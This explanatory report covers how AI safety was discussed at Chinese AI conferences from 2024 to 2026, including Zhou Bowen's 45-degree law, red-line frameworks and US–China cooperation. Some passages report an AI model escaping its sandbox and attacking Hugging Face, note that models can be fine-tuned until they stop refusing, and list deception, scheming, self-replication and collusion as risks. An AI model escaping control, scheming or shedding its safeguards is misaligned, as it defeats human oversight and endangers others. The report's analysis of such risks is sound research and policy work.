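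The panelists who followed agreed that current tests were insufficient and ad hoc. Xiong Deyi of Tianjin University wanted tests to cover misalignment, catastrophic misuse and the dangers of more autonomous systems. Wei argued for third-party testing, which he called a public good that lowers safety costs for industry. His argument is reasonable, although CAICT is itself a third-party tester.

Meserole asked for a shared vocabulary, so that a term like "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) would mean the same thing everywhere. Singapore's chief AI officer, Ruimin He, described AI Verify, an open-source testing toolkit that his country had shared with industry. That December, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed-door workshop on international agreement about safety testing, for more than 20 researchers and other specialists. The workshop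 continued the panel's subject, but the two organisations may have planned to work together anyway.

### Guidance for policy

Much of the policy session had little to do with frontier risk. Gaël Varoquaux, a researcher at Inria, France's national institute for computer science, presented the findings of a French government commission. He listed the harms as misinformation, privacy leaks, bias and the concentration of power in the AI industry. He also stressed France's commitment to open-source software. Ruimin He advised policymakers to be humble and to doubt that they must choose between innovation and regulation. Mark Nitzberg, who directed Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, made a similar argument and added that red lines are not the same as a pause in development.

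Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing and a member of a UN advisory body on AI, disagreed with risk-based regulation, which many of the others took for granted. Risk-based regulation puts heavier duties on more dangerous AI systems, and the European Union's AI Act is the best-known example. Zhang pointed out limitations of this approach and said that China was pursuing a strategy based on values, guided by a "community of shared future for humankind", one of Xi Jinping's foreign-policy phrases. The strategy would separate immediate risks from uncertain future effects, consider both short-term and long-term needs, and cover infrastructure as well as the development and use of AI.

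The written account records her conclusion more fully than her reasons. One plausible reason is that a regulator can't put a danger in the right tier without some idea of how likely it is, and nobody has a reliable estimate for the long-term effects of AI. But values don't remove the problem, because two regulators who both put humanity's shared future first could still disagree about whether to allow the release of a powerful model. They would have to discuss its risks to settle the matter.

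She also did not speak for everyone in China. Zhang Ya-Qin, the former Baidu president who now led a research institute at Tsinghua, had spoken that morning and wanted a tiered system. He had published the same five proposals a month earlier in *人工智能发展的一些观点* (Zhang Ya-Qin, 2024). He recommended strict standards for high-risk uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, labels on AI-generated content, and a person or company answerable for every robot. His red lines ruled out systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval, or that improperly seek power. Scientists at the second IDAIS meeting, held in Beijing that March, had also asked for red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

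Zhang Linghan called China a "leading follower" in AI, whose rules had to help the technology develop while making clear who was legally responsible for harm. She said a planned national AI law would serve as a "calling card" for explaining the Chinese model abroad. Her remarks fit what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another speaker at the forum, wrote seven weeks later in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024). He judged that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

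Speakers also disagreed about how much to spend on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin proposed 10 per cent of AI research and development spending, while Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one third. A laboratory that spends 1 billion yuan a year on AI research would spend 100 million on safety under Zhang's proposal and about 333 million under Ji's.

The one-third figure matches a paper by Bengio and colleagues, which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third" of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Zhang had co-signed that paper, so his 10 per cent figure is puzzling. He may have thought a lower figure would be easier to win in China. The two proposals also cover somewhat different things, because his essay refers to at least 10 per cent of investment in large models and includes policy research as well as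 technical research.

Neither figure comes with a calculation. The main argument for both is that the current share is very low; the *Science* paper cites an estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. It also matters what counts as safety research, because Chinese developers already have to test their models for forbidden content. A company that counted this testing could move towards either target without studying loss of control. Zhang and Ji spoke in different parts of the programme, and there is no record that they debated the difference.

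### The 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, proposed a rule about results rather than budgets at WAIC's plenary on 4 July, and returned to it in his closing remarks at the forum the next day. The Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News (2024) describes his chart in its report on the plenary, *探索人工智能45°平衡律*. The horizontal axis showed AI's capability, which was growing exponentially, and the vertical axis showed safety, where progress was scattered and usually came after the fact. Zhou blamed this on unequal investment in talent, computing power and systematic research, and said the imbalance left AI's development limping.

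His "45-degree law" states that safety and capability should advance in step over the long run, roughly along the diagonal of the chart. His colleague Wang Yingchun told the forum that this meant a ratio of about 1:1. Short-term departures are acceptable, but development should not stay on either side of the line for long. Staying above it would put too much emphasis on safety and hold back progress and industrial use.

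Suppose a model scores 20 points for capability and 20 for safety. If its successor gains 30 points of capability but only 10 of safety, it scores 50 and 30, well below the diagonal. The developer could return to the line by raising safety 20 points before making the model any more capable. Or it could raise both scores equally, to 60 and 40, for example. That path has a slope of 45 degrees, but safety stays 20 points behind capability. Zhou's warning against staying below the line suggests that he meant the first option, though "advancing in step" could describe either.

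A bigger problem is that nobody had defined a unit of safety. Suppose engineers reduce the share of attacks that succeed against a model from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The share the model resists rises from 90 to 99 per cent, a gain of a tenth, while the average number of attempts an attacker needs rises from 10 to 100, a tenfold gain. If capability doubled in the same period, the model would be far below the line on the first measure and far above it on the second. An angle on a chart has no meaning until somebody fixes the units on both axes. Capability has many tests but no agreed scale, and safety is even harder to measure because it includes protection against events that have never happened.

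Even with good units, equal progress might be the wrong target. A weak model needs little protection because it can't do much harm, while one that could help design a pathogen needs protection that almost never fails. The amount of safety required may therefore jump when a model gains a particular ability. Zhou's rule also sets no limit on time spent below the line and no penalty for staying there too long. Bengio and colleagues want stricter rules, under which developers must show that their plans keep risk within acceptable limits and governments are ready to halt development if worrying abilities appear.

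Zhou backed the slogan with a research programme that he called a causal ladder, in homage to Judea Pearl, a Turing laureate known for his work on cause and effect. Its lowest rung is alignment with human preferences, the standard method for chatbots. On the second, researchers intervene in a system to find out what causes its behaviour. At the top, the system examines the likely effects of its own actions before it acts. Zhou said most current work was still on the lowest rung, with some attempts at the second. The ladder is more useful than the diagonal because researchers can use it to decide what to work on. However, a system that can reflect on its actions might also be better at hiding its intentions.

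That December his laboratory published a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which calls the law a "guiding principle". That term is more accurate than "law", since Zhou was recommending how developers should act rather than describing an observed regularity. State media were less cautious. A year after the forum, Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) described the law as moving from concept to practical application, but still gave no unit for measuring safety.

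The reports of Zhou's two speeches also differ in tone. The newspaper's account of the plenary lists data leaks, fake content, bias and jobs, then mentions loss of control as something in science-fiction films, though Zhou also cited the 2023 statement on extinction risk. At the forum, he directly named loss of control as a danger that grows as AI approaches what he called "SuperAI". He may have thought the smaller audience was readier to hear this, or the reporter may have found films easier to write about.

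### International cooperation

Sheehan argued that the United States and China should prioritize "safety in parallel" over "safety by agreement". He thought their leaders would find it hard to agree on AI safety soon. Meanwhile, policy and technical experts could compare good practices, and each country could apply the lessons at home. This might later help the leaders reach an agreement.

Two years later he developed the idea in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), after the two governments had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Each country, he writes, will reduce risk because it considers this essential to its own security, whatever the other does. Contact still helps, because experts can exchange methods of testing for dangerous abilities and each government gets some idea of how seriously the other takes the problem. Otherwise, both will assume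 that the other is racing ahead with no precautions. Sheehan doesn't think this requires trust, because specialists can usually tell from a detailed conversation whether their counterparts have really thought about a risk.

He recognises that some methods of testing a model also help to build a more capable one. He therefore proposes sharing techniques that mostly improve safety, such as one that makes a model 25 per cent safer but only 2 per cent more capable. These percentages, like Zhou's diagonal, require a unit of safety that does not exist, but experts could often tell the clear cases apart in practice. He also warns against using the dialogue to bargain over American limits on chip exports, because a government that adopts safety measures as a favour to somebody else will do so half-heartedly.

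The idea suits dangers that would hurt the country that caused them, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. It is weaker where a country would lose its lead by being cautious, because each side may prefer that the other be cautious first. Better information could make this worse if one side learned that the other was neglecting safety. Sheehan accepts that his approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on how the technology develops.

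Other speakers at the forum wanted to build institutions sooner. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian think tank, presented a draft framework convention. States would first agree on broad principles, then negotiate detailed protocols on particular problems. The principles were to reduce global risks, share the benefits of AI and include all countries in decisions. He warned that people were probably underestimating how fast AI would develop. If he was right, both patient exchanges between experts and a treaty might take too long.

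Robert Trager of Oxford University wanted international safety standards and a reporting system that gives countries a reason to adopt them, though he didn't think every question needed an international answer. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called for a central AI office at the United Nations. He also introduced the Chinese AI Safety Network and spoke of "harmonious symbiosis", in which people and AI systems adapt to each other. That idea is hard to reconcile with his support for red lines, unless people and AI systems adapt only within those lines.

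Xue Lan, the director of Tsinghua's governance institute, and Tino Cuéllar, then the president of the Carnegie Endowment, discussed the official talks on AI between the US and China. Both acknowledged that the two governments may have expected different things from the talks. Cuéllar saw a shared interest in comparing safety evaluation methods. Xue wanted China to be included in global discussions and promised that China would include others in its own initiatives. Both also valued meetings between experts outside government.

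## How did safety reach the main stage in Shanghai in 2025 and 2026?

In 2024 WAIC had three flagship sessions, "Global AI Governance", "Industrial Development" and "Scientific Frontiers". Speakers raised safety in them, but the subject had no flagship of its own. It got one on 26 July 2025, when the organisers held a plenary called "Development and Safety". On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the opening ceremony that governments had to keep improving their measures against loss of control.

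Shanghai's World AI Conference drew a large audience in both years. More than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries attended the 2025 opening, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025).

### A plenary with safety in its title

CnAISDA ran the three-hour plenary in 2025, which Concordia AI calls the association's first major public activity. CnAISDA had first appeared that February at the AI Action Summit in France. Wu Wei, Shanghai's executive vice-mayor, opened the plenary by saying that AI safety was a shared problem and that countries urgently needed a consensus on it.

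Huo Fupeng, director of the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the National Development and Reform Commission, called for international work on frontier safety research and standards. He praised the Shanghai AI Lab's 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example of such thinking. The law is Zhou Bowen's rule that safety should keep pace with capability. Huo also said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which no official had publicly confirmed before.

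The safety plenary had moderate official backing. The most senior central government official mentioned in Concordia AI's account was the head of a centre under the planning commission. The plenary on scientific frontiers, held the same day, had a vice-minister of science and technology and China's climate envoy on stage, as well as a vice-mayor.

The title was also less specific than it sounds in English. Chinese leaders often pair "development" with *anquan*, which translators translate as either "safety" or "security", so a plenary with this title could have been entirely about data protection. Premier Li Qiang told the opening ceremony that countries urgently had to agree on how to balance the two. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) translated the pair as "development and security", while Concordia AI wrote "development and safety".

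Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, was more explicit, calling the rapid development of AI a "double-edged sword" and warning that people could misuse advanced systems in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At WAIC a year earlier, his colleague Wei Kai had presented CAICT's safety benchmark, whose red lines mostly concerned social ethics.

These weapons pose different problems for model testers. The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot can't supply. Some toxins and pathogens require more skill but use materials that are easier to get, so good advice from a chatbot could add more to the danger. Yu's warning grouped them all together, and it matters mainly because Yu, as head of CAICT, can turn a concern into test questions. CAICT's benchmark gave frontier risks more weight from February 2026, though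 the plenary may not have been the reason.

The other speakers included the Turing laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and David Patterson, as well as Xue Lan. The organisers also released an updated set of voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies at the session.

### Zheng Nanning on self-improving AI

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University and a member of one of China's national academies, gave a more surprising speech at the Main Forum. He had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. That April he had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 top officials, on AI.

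He spoke about a shift from "model-driven" to "intent-driven" AI, meaning systems that can understand a goal, make a plan, grasp cause and effect, and work with other AI agents. He gave one slide to safety and governance. He argued that AI was already showing some capacity to improve itself, and that a system in charge of its own training would develop faster, perhaps beyond what people could predict or control. He added that companies and countries that rush to deploy AI may gain a temporary advantage, but their systems will probably be harder to explain and supervise.

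Researchers call the process he described recursive self-improvement. Suppose a laboratory takes 12 months to build a model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. Four generations would take 22.5 months (12, 6, 3 and 1.5) instead of four years. If people need two months to test each model, the fourth would be ready two weeks before they finished testing the third. Testing would fall behind even if nobody was careless, because development would speed up while testing stayed at the same pace.

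The argument depends heavily on the halving, which is only an assumption. Research needs ideas, but also chips and experiments, which may not speed up just because the researcher does. If each generation took ten months, the same testers would have no trouble.

Concordia AI lists Zheng's speech among its key takeaways as a warning about loss of control, but later says only that he "appeared to voice concern". The more cautious wording seems right because the evidence is a single slide, and the April briefing doesn't show that he told the Politburo the same thing. Still, the leadership consults him, and he raised the danger himself at a conference where the best-known warnings had come from foreign guests.

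Hinton and Bengio gave keynotes at the same forum, where Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhou Bowen discussed safety on a panel. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, talked with Harry Shum, once a senior executive at Microsoft. Both wanted the United States and China to cooperate to keep AI under human control. Schmidt proposed red lines and personnel exchanges, and he wanted the two countries to deal with proliferation. Shum suggested joint basic research and regular talks on particular topics, which might build some trust.

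### The Shanghai AI Lab's red lines

Zhou returned to his 45-degree law at the plenary on scientific frontiers. He now proposed five levels of AI, L1 to L5, with safety standards for each. A system at L4, which he called "Architect", would outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields. Zhou said such a system should be able to reflect on itself as it evolves, so that it stays safe.

This is hard to check at the level where it matters most. If a system is better than 99 per cent of experts, very few people can judge whether its account of its own behaviour is true. A developer would need evidence that doesn't come from the system.

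The laboratory's other releases that day were more useful for this purpose. With Concordia AI as co-author, it published a framework that tells developers how to manage severe risks from general-purpose models. The framework covers seven areas:

- cyberattack
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that AI systems carry out without human control
- deception and scheming
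- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The framework sets red lines and early warning indicators. In 2024 Zhou had called the warning level a yellow line. A developer who learns that a model has reached the yellow line should still have time to add protection before it crosses the red line. An accompanying technical report evaluates 18 leading models for signs that they have crossed either line.

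A list like this partly addresses the complaint that Zhou's law had no unit of safety, because testers can check whether a model copied itself to another machine even though nobody can say how safe it is overall. The list also includes dangers that speakers had raised at WAIC. Yang Yaodong of Peking University had discussed self-replication at the 2024 forum, and Zheng's worry about self-improvement is close to the item on uncontrolled research.

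The laboratory also announced a project on formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification. The project verifies the code that AI coding agents write, a narrower and more tractable target than the provably safe AI systems that Max Tegmark and Dawn Song had hoped for. Verified code only does what somebody specified, so the method does not protect against a bad specification or a user with bad intentions.

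### Sixteen forums instead of fifteen

Safety's move to the main stage did not bring many more sessions. Concordia AI's count of safety and governance forums rose only from 15 to 16, out of more than 100. Because that count includes governance, the number of forums on frontier risk must have been smaller, perhaps much smaller.

China Daily reported a total of 158 forums in 2026 but gave no figure for safety. In 2024, 15 of the 107 forums, or 14 per cent, were on safety and governance. The same share of 158 would be about 22, so only a higher count would show that the subject had grown faster than the conference.

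Concordia AI's own session in 2025 was titled "AI Safety and Governance Forum", without the word "Frontier" that began its 2024 title. Concordia also published reports on AI safety in China and in Singapore during the conference. It ran a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with Tsinghua, Oxford University and the Carnegie Endowment, under the Chatham House rule.

A more public meeting, the fourth IDAIS, took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, just before WAIC. Scientists there signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that asked developers for safety assurances and governments for verifiable red lines. Earlier IDAIS statements had mostly described the danger as a future one, but this one stated that some existing systems already show the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

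Officials from over 30 countries and international organisations gave safety less attention at their ministerial meeting during WAIC 2025. Risk prevention was on the agenda, but the published summary emphasised cooperation and the gap between rich and poor countries. Yin Hejun, the science minister, named technological monopolies and the AI divide as the major challenges.

### How the leaders' wording changed

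Li Qiang spoke at the opening of WAIC in both 2024 and 2025. According to *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, his 2024 speech mentioned new challenges in law, security, employment and ethics. He then made three proposals, for cooperation on innovation, inclusive development and joint governance. He ended the last proposal by calling for rules that would keep AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". Anadolu Agency's *Chinese Premier warns* (2024) reported that he also said of AI's risks that "no country can stay out of it".

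Li stressed human control more in 2025, saying that AI had to remain a tool that people harness and control, however it changed. He also acknowledged that its risks had caused widespread concern. Otherwise the published summary of his speech was much like the previous year's, and Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, saw few updates in it on China's position on safety.

Xi's speech was more detailed. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four "observations" about how countries should develop AI, and the second was almost entirely about risk. He asked countries to take seriously the "various types of inherent and secondary risks that AI may trigger". He also asked them to develop laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to prevent malicious use, and to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he said governments must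 "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

The Chinese for "inherent and secondary risks" is 内生和衍生风险 (*neisheng he yansheng fengxian*). *Neisheng* means arising from within, and *yansheng* means derived from something else. Xi gave no examples, but an inherent risk might be a model that behaves unpredictably because of how its developers trained it, and a secondary risk might be unemployment caused by the model's widespread use.

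Analysts interpret "inherent" and "secondary" slightly differently. Arcesati thinks "inherent" might point to concern about flaws in model design. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and contributed to the collection by Graylin and colleagues, takes the two words to mean risks internal and external to AI systems, and sees an overlap with Western worries about misalignment and misuse. But Xi mentioned misuse separately, immediately afterwards, so "secondary" probably covers more than misuse.

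Xi's sentence about loss of control (失控, *shikong*) is stronger in Chinese than in the official English translation. In English, he notes that AI is advancing at a staggering speed and then lists things that governments must do. In Chinese, he said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. This is close to Zhou's idea that safety should keep pace with capability, although Xi didn't mention Zhou or his law.

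Elsewhere the translators made him sound more concerned about safety than he did in Chinese. In the English text, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In Chinese, Xi said that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, a familiar formula. Another phrase in the same passage, "safe, secure and controllable", is 安全、可靠、可控 in Chinese, literally "safe, reliable and controllable", which matches the official English summary of Li's speech in 2024. A reader who compared only the English texts might notice a change of wording where Xi had repeated an old phrase.

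Arcesati calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi had used the term at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, says leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it briefly along with other governance topics. Her description fits Li's 2024 proposals but not Xi's second observation.

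Li had already said a year earlier that people must stay in control. The full text of Xi's speech is public, while Li's 2025 speech is known only from summaries, and Concordia AI's staff heard him discuss some of these topics in more depth. Some of the apparent change between 2025 and 2026 may therefore come from what the government chose to publish. That choice is also informative, because officials put Xi's words about loss of control on the permanent record in two languages.

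Paul Triolo, another contributor to the collection by Graylin and colleagues, calls Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking". He recalls a leading AI safety researcher joking at the conference that Xi's comments "could have been written by me". That is an exaggeration, since Xi named no particular weapon and set no threshold. Yu had been more specific about such things in 2025. Xi also ended his remarks on risk by objecting to countries that stretch the idea of national security, presumably a reference to American limits on chip exports.

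Later that day the conference returned to business topics. *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026), China Daily's report on the Main Forum, opens with a promise that China will continue to empower industries through AI. The report may leave out much of what was said, but Zheng, Hinton and Bengio had talked about safety at the same forum a year earlier.

The foreign leaders and officials at the conference also received a Chair's Statement. *Global leaders back new framework for AI governance at Shanghai Summit*, from Kenya's public broadcaster KBC, reports that the statement highlights the risks of powerful frontier models. It calls for stronger laws, technical monitoring and early warning, much as Xi did. It also covers data, energy, jobs, open-source software and the gap between rich and poor countries.

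### The Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum

Concordia AI held its 2026 forum on the morning of 19 July, two days after Xi's speech. The title changed again, to "Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum". Agents were a theme of the whole conference.

Yicai's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026), which relays a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, reports more than 20 experts and policymakers. Concordia AI features Bengio, Zhou and Xue most prominently, along with Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist who led the White House science office for part of the Biden presidency, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's envoy on digital technology. The CCTV report also mentions people from leading AI companies in China and abroad, but doesn't name the companies. This was a significant addition, because none of the forum's speakers in 2024 had come from a Chinese company that builds large models.

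The programme's three parts covered monitoring frontier risks, agents that escape control and the emergency response to them, and risk management around the world. The organisers released five pieces of work, including technical tools, a grading standard and an emergency plan.

Emergency management is a newer subject than testing. If an agent starts using computers without permission, the people responsible first have to notice, which requires recording what the agent does. They then have to revoke its passwords, cut off its network access, look for copies, and warn everyone else who runs the same model, since it may happen to them too. A company can do most of this alone if the agent stays on the company's machines. Once the agent has reached someone else's machines, the response depends on whom the company can contact and how much it is willing to admit.

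Xi had asked for early warning and emergency response two days before, but the organisers can hardly have built the programme around his speech. Concordia AI had already run its workshop on the same two subjects at WAIC in 2025, and Bengio had called for early warning systems at the 2024 forum. Xi may not have got the ideas from these events, because the same ideas were circulating in many other places.

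The subject became less hypothetical that same month when, according to Triolo, an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models.

The attack also bears on open-weight models, one of the forum's main subjects. Anyone can download, run and modify such a model because its developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training. According to Loke, the defenders in the Hugging Face case used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, after an American proprietary model had refused to help with cyber defence. Safeguards that block attackers can also block defenders, and the open-weight model let these defenders get around them.

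Attackers can take the same route. Anyone with the weights can train a model a little further until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. Emergency response works badly for open models because no single company can shut them down. Xi encouraged open source in his first observation and demanded permanent human control in his second, but did not discuss how the two fit together. The Chair's Statement endorses "responsible" open-source development, which does not resolve this either.

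The matter was urgent because the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released its powerful Kimi K3 model just before the conference. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China notes that Chinese companies might stop publishing their best models because they are increasingly expensive to train and become more dangerous to release as they improve. She thinks Xi's speech shows that China isn't ready to give up open source yet.

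Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Alvin Wang Graylin at WAIC that the government had not pressured them to close their models. Yet Reuters and the Financial Times reported that month that the authorities were considering export controls on advanced models. Graylin offers three explanations: the laboratories may not have heard about the plans, officials may disagree, or the planned restriction may be narrower than a general move to closed models. The reports concerned access from abroad, and a rule meant to keep valuable technology in China would not necessarily protect anyone from misuse there.

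The forum's speakers also discussed recursive self-improvement, the subject of Zheng's slide in 2025. Its outcome in China depends partly on computing power, because Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips. Several people told Graylin that American export limits can make AI less safe by leaving less computing power for tests, though these people have a commercial interest in saying so. The chip shortage would also slow self-improvement, so extra chips would help safety only if laboratories used enough of them for testing.

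Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform on the forum day. The platform evaluates leading models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In an update that August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If version 2.0 also changed the scoring, that may explain some of the rise. Concordia AI's earlier report, on the first quarter of 2026, had found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

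## What did the two Beijing conferences do after 2023?

OpenAI returned to the BAAI Conference in June 2024, a year after Sam Altman had asked for China's help in making AI safe, to discuss a different subject. Aditya Ramesh, who led the teams behind OpenAI's image and video generators, talked with Saining Xie of New York University about the future of models that combine text, pictures and video.

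It is unclear whether BAAI repeated its safety forum in 2024. Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) describes the opening ceremony and BAAI's new releases at length and does not mention a safety forum. But it names only about a dozen of the more than 200 scholars and industry experts who took part over two days, so it could easily have left out a parallel session. It is also unclear whether there was a safety session in 2025, let alone who chaired it or how technical the talks were.

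At the 2024 opening, the heads of Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and ModelBest, four Chinese companies that build large models, discussed the route to AGI, open versus closed development, and business models. Leaders like these were missing from Concordia AI's safety forum at WAIC three weeks later.

Zhang Ya-Qin spoke at both events. In Beijing he discussed trends in general AI with Kai-Fu Lee, head of another model developer, 01.AI. Zhang published his proposals for red lines the same month, so he may well have raised them, but Synced reported only the general topic.

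### What BAAI released in 2024

Most of the conference's technical content was about making models more capable or cheaper to train. For example, BAAI and China Telecom presented a language model with a trillion parameters and said they had trained it and two smaller versions with 9 per cent of the usual computing power. A few releases were also somewhat relevant to safety.

One was Emu 3, a model that understands and produces text, images and video. BAAI planned to publish it gradually, after safety evaluations and more training, which is the right order for an open release. BAAI did not specify the evaluations, which for a video generator may have been mostly about fake footage and forbidden content. BAAI also planned to publish the trillion-parameter language model, but Synced mentions no safety evaluations before that release. The language model seems more likely than Emu 3 to give useful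 advice to someone planning an attack.

BAAI and Peking University also released HalluDial, a set of more than 18,000 rounds of dialogue and 140,000 responses for measuring hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Checking responses against the facts shows how often a model is wrong, but not whether the errors are mistakes or deception. A deceptive model has the right answer but gives a different one. To detect that, a tester would need to examine the model's internal workings or find that it answers the same question correctly when it has no reason to mislead.

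BAAI had also worked with Singapore's media and technology regulator to supply evaluation data and models to the AI Verify Foundation, with which Concordia AI held a workshop that December. Speakers at these conferences often ask for this kind of practical cooperation on testing between countries. BAAI announced the work at the conference, but there is no sign that it began there.

Two years later, Cradle looks like the most relevant release. It is a framework that lets an AI agent operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. BAAI and Kunlun Tech tried it on games and office software. Cradle collects information, reviews what has happened so far, works out the next task, uses stored skills, plans its actions and saves the results.

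Most agents at the time reached other programs through an API, an interface that a program's makers provide for other software. The makers decide what the interface allows, so they can let an agent read a calendar without letting it delete anything. Cradle does not need an API, so an agent built on it can in principle do whatever the logged-in user can do. Anyone who wants to limit the agent has to restrict that user's account or watch the agent at work. Synced presents this generality as an advantage, which it is, but does not discuss control.

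### The 2026 conference

By June 2026, BAAI listed AI safety among its conference topics, alongside robots and education. Its press release (Barchart, 2026) gives no chair, speakers or title for a safety session, so the amount of time spent on the subject is unknown.

Whitfield Diffie, a pioneer of public-key cryptography and a Turing laureate, came to Beijing and gave a keynote at the opening ceremony on security and trust in a world of AI agents. BAAI published only the topic, but it clearly relates to his field. In public-key cryptography, each party keeps a private key secret and gives a matching public key to everybody. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. An agent that manages somebody's bank account could check signatures this way and ignore orders that a stranger had hidden in a web page.

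Signatures show who gave an order, but not whether the agent will carry it out as its owner intended. An agent with a valid key and a bad plan would pass every check. Safe agents need this kind of security, but it falls far short of alignment, even though the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

In a live podcast, Huang Tiejun and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, discussed the risks as well as the benefits of releasing large numbers of autonomous agents into the world, and how people and AI might coexist in the long run. Huang had been fairly relaxed about regulation in 2023.

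A roundtable on foundation models discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops itself. The panelists were BAAI president Wang Zhongyuan, Zhu Jun and Liu Zhiyuan of Tsinghua, Luo Fuli of Xiaomi, and Bo An of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. According to BAAI, they agreed that such AI could become "a catalyst for future advances in AI". Zheng Nanning had said in Shanghai in 2025 that people might be unable to predict or control it.

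The panel may have been less optimistic than BAAI's summary. Zhu was the professor who had asked Yann LeCun in 2023 what would happen if the safeguards in his proposed system failed, and press releases tend to leave out doubts. Still, BAAI chose to publicize the hopeful part of the discussion.

BAAI's safety research is easier to find than its conference sessions. In May 2026, a month before the conference, it released the FlagSafe platform with Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and at least four other Chinese institutions, as Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) briefly reports. The platform brings together existing research projects on attacking models, defending them and examining their internals.

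"White box" work, which inspects a model from the inside, is the most interesting of these for frontier risk. A tester with access to a model's internal activations can look for signs that the model treats test questions differently from ordinary ones, which might catch a model that behaves well only during tests. Taibo's item is too short to show whether any of the projects includes this.

### The Zhongguancun Forum

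The evidence on the Zhongguancun Forum is weaker. Its 2026 AI day had a core forum on open-source AI and six parallel sessions. The open-source forum was a natural place to discuss weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but it is unclear whether that forum or any of the sessions covered them, which organizations would have run such a session, or what they released. The same is true of the 2024 and 2025 forums.

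Similar names make the forum's record look fuller than it is. The BAAI Conference met in 2026 at the Zhongguancun International Innovation Center, so a report of an AI safety talk "at Zhongguancun" may be about BAAI's event. There is also a Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national research institution. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a commentary by experts from the laboratory, published in an information security journal, on a new government-backed safety framework. The experts called catastrophic AI risks "unknown unknowns" and cited warnings by Geoffrey Hinton and the IDAIS scientists, but their commentary is not evidence of what anyone said at the forum.

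Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, the forum's opening speaker in 2026, had addressed AI safety at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. He called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", the usual Chinese metaphor for a danger that is likely and visible but neglected. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI notes that top officials rarely use the rhino metaphor for a specific risk, and that government action tended to follow when they used it about finance.

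Yet the official summary of Ding's opening speech at the Zhongguancun Forum does not mention AI. The summary may have left something out, but if it is accurate, the most likely explanation is the difference in occasion. In Davos he was speaking to foreigners about competition between countries, which is not the main business of the Zhongguancun Forum. The omission is therefore weak evidence that he had stopped worrying.

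### Beijing's own safety institutes

According to Concordia AI, Beijing's city government set up a laboratory for AI safety and governance in September 2024, two months after Shanghai's did the same. Zeng Yi, who had spoken at the Shanghai safety forum that July, is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The Beijing laboratory and the institute may be the same body, since their names are close enough to be different translations of one name.

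Zeng's institute studies frontier risk, and in February 2026 its researchers published a benchmark that covers, among other things, risky autonomy in agents, the use of AI in science, and catastrophic and existential risks. They tested more than twenty leading models and found weaknesses in many of these areas. It is unclear whether the institute has presented its results at either of Beijing's two big conferences.

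Zeng spoke in Beijing on 15 July 2026, two days before WAIC opened, at a symposium on the "coordinated governance of frontier AI safety risks". The World Internet Conference organised the symposium, which was not part of either Beijing conference. Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global* quotes Zeng as saying that rich countries are much better prepared for AI risks than others and that the United Nations should provide the central platform for governing them.

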